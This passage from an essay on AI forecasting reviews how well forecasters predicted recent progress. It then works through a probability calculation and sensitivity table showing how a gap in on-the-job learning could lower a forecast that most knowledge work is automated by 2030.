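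Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. What the leaders predicted for six months out usually took six to 18 months. This is a reason to give the institute's medians less weight, though errors about the next 18 months don't prove that a forecaster is wrong about 2050.

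People who expect fast progress also disagree with one another. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic study, says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less than even odds. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report and that others should have changed their minds months earlier. Anthropic had officially predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this unlikely and says it would have been better if the company had also predicted some earlier steps that people could check.

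### Putting the gap into a probability

A small calculation shows how much the gap could change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that AI will be able to automate most knowledge work by the end of 2030, and makes three guesses:

- There is a 50% chance that scaling will have gone far enough by then, leaving aside on-the-job learning.
- There is a 40% chance that someone will have solved on-the-job learning by then.
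- There is a 50% chance that learning is needed at all, whatever happens with the other two.

If learning isn't needed, scaling is enough. If it is needed, both have to arrive. The forecast is therefore

P = S × (1 − N) + B × N,

where S is the chance of sufficient scaling, N is the chance that learning is needed, and B is the chance that scaling and learning both arrive by 2030.

B, the chance that scaling and learning both succeed, depends on how the two are related. If they are independent, B is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, and the forecast is 0.25 + 0.10 = 35%. If they overlap as much as possible, scaling succeeds whenever learning does, so B is 40% and the forecast is 0.25 + 0.20 = 45%. The gap therefore lowers the original 50% forecast by 5 to 15 percentage points.

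The next table changes one guess at a time and keeps the other two as they were.

| Guess changed | Forecast without the gap | Forecast if independent | Forecast if they coincide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 35% | 45% |
| Sufficient scaling: 30% | 30% | 21% | 30% |
| Sufficient scaling: 70% | 70% | 49% | 55% |
| Learning solved: 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Learning solved: 80% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
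| Learning needed: 20% | 50% | 44% | 48% |
| Learning needed: 80% | 50% | 26% | 42% |

In the second row, learning has a 40% chance of being solved and scaling only 30%. If the arrivals coincide, scaling is therefore always the last to arrive, and the gap makes no difference. The gap has the most effect on the forecast of someone who is confident about scaling, doubtful about learning and sure that most jobs require learning on the job, which is close to Patel's position in 2025.

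Kokotajlo's view belongs near the right-hand column. He expects that once AI is good enough at coding, it will speed up work on learning, so if scaling is fast, learning probably gets solved too. Limits on chips and money could also slow both together. But fast scaling could instead make a solution to learning less likely, since companies might neglect learning if they put nearly everything into scaling because it was working. At the extreme, fast scaling and a solution to learning would never both arrive by 2030, and the forecast would fall to 25%.

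All of this assumes that the first 50% left out the gap. If the forecaster had already allowed for the chance that AI wouldn't learn the video editor's job, and 50% was the forecast for automation itself, no revision is needed. With the same guesses about learning, and if learning arrives independently of scaling progress, this forecaster must have believed that scaling had about a 71% chance of going far enough (0.71 × 0.7 ≈ 50%). Multiplying by 0.7 again would count the gap twice and lower the forecast to 35%.

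Extrapolating METR's time horizons, which are measured on self-contained tasks, probably leaves out most of the gap in on-the-job learning. Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, are predicting when a system will meet every requirement in the question's definition. Those who think the requirements include learning on the job should already have allowed for the gap in their dates.
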